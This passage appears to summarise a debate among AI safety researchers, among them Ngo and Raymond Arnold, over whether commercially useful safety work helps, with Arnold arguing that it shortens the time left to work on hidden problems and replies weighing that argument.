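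Ngo doubts that anyone can do the accounting Marks asked for. He wants the community to treat appeals to unobservable alternatives as rationalization unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter objected that such a strict norm would rule out too much useful work, and that he saw no better way to choose between plans than to ask what would happen under each. The commenter is right that people can't avoid that question, and Ngo's rule would exclude many honest claims of benefit as well as excuses for harm.

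### Arnold's objection

Raymond Arnold, who under the name Raemon had asked 80,000 Hours to drop its OpenAI job listings, also objected that revealing a problem early gives researchers no extra time to work on it. He applied it to commercially useful safety work in general. He argued that companies will fix visible problems that cost them money but have little reason to work on problems that are hard to see or explain, even if those turn out to be the fatal ones.

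Suppose researchers start in 2020, models good enough to reveal a visible problem appear in 2026, and dangerous AI arrives in 2030. Researchers have four years to work on the visible problem and ten to work on a hidden one. If commercially useful safety work brings the 2026 and 2030 dates forward by a year, they still have four years for the visible problem but only nine for the hidden one. Arnold concluded that such work is "probably worse than useless" unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise. He acknowledged that there might be good reasons, such as the effect on a company's culture or the danger of an overhang.

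The best reply was that companies may work on a visible problem even when the world is not alarmed enough to stop for it. In the example, they might spend the first two of their four years on other things, or settle for a partial fix that keeps customers happy. A safety team that starts at once could then make a difference, even on a visible problem that is profitable to solve.

The person who made this reply still accepted a weaker version of the objection. The more visible a problem is, the more people will work on it anyway, so each additional researcher matters less. Researchers then do more good by making hidden problems visible and measuring how dangerous AI has become. He thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do much more good at an independent evaluator or a government testing institute.
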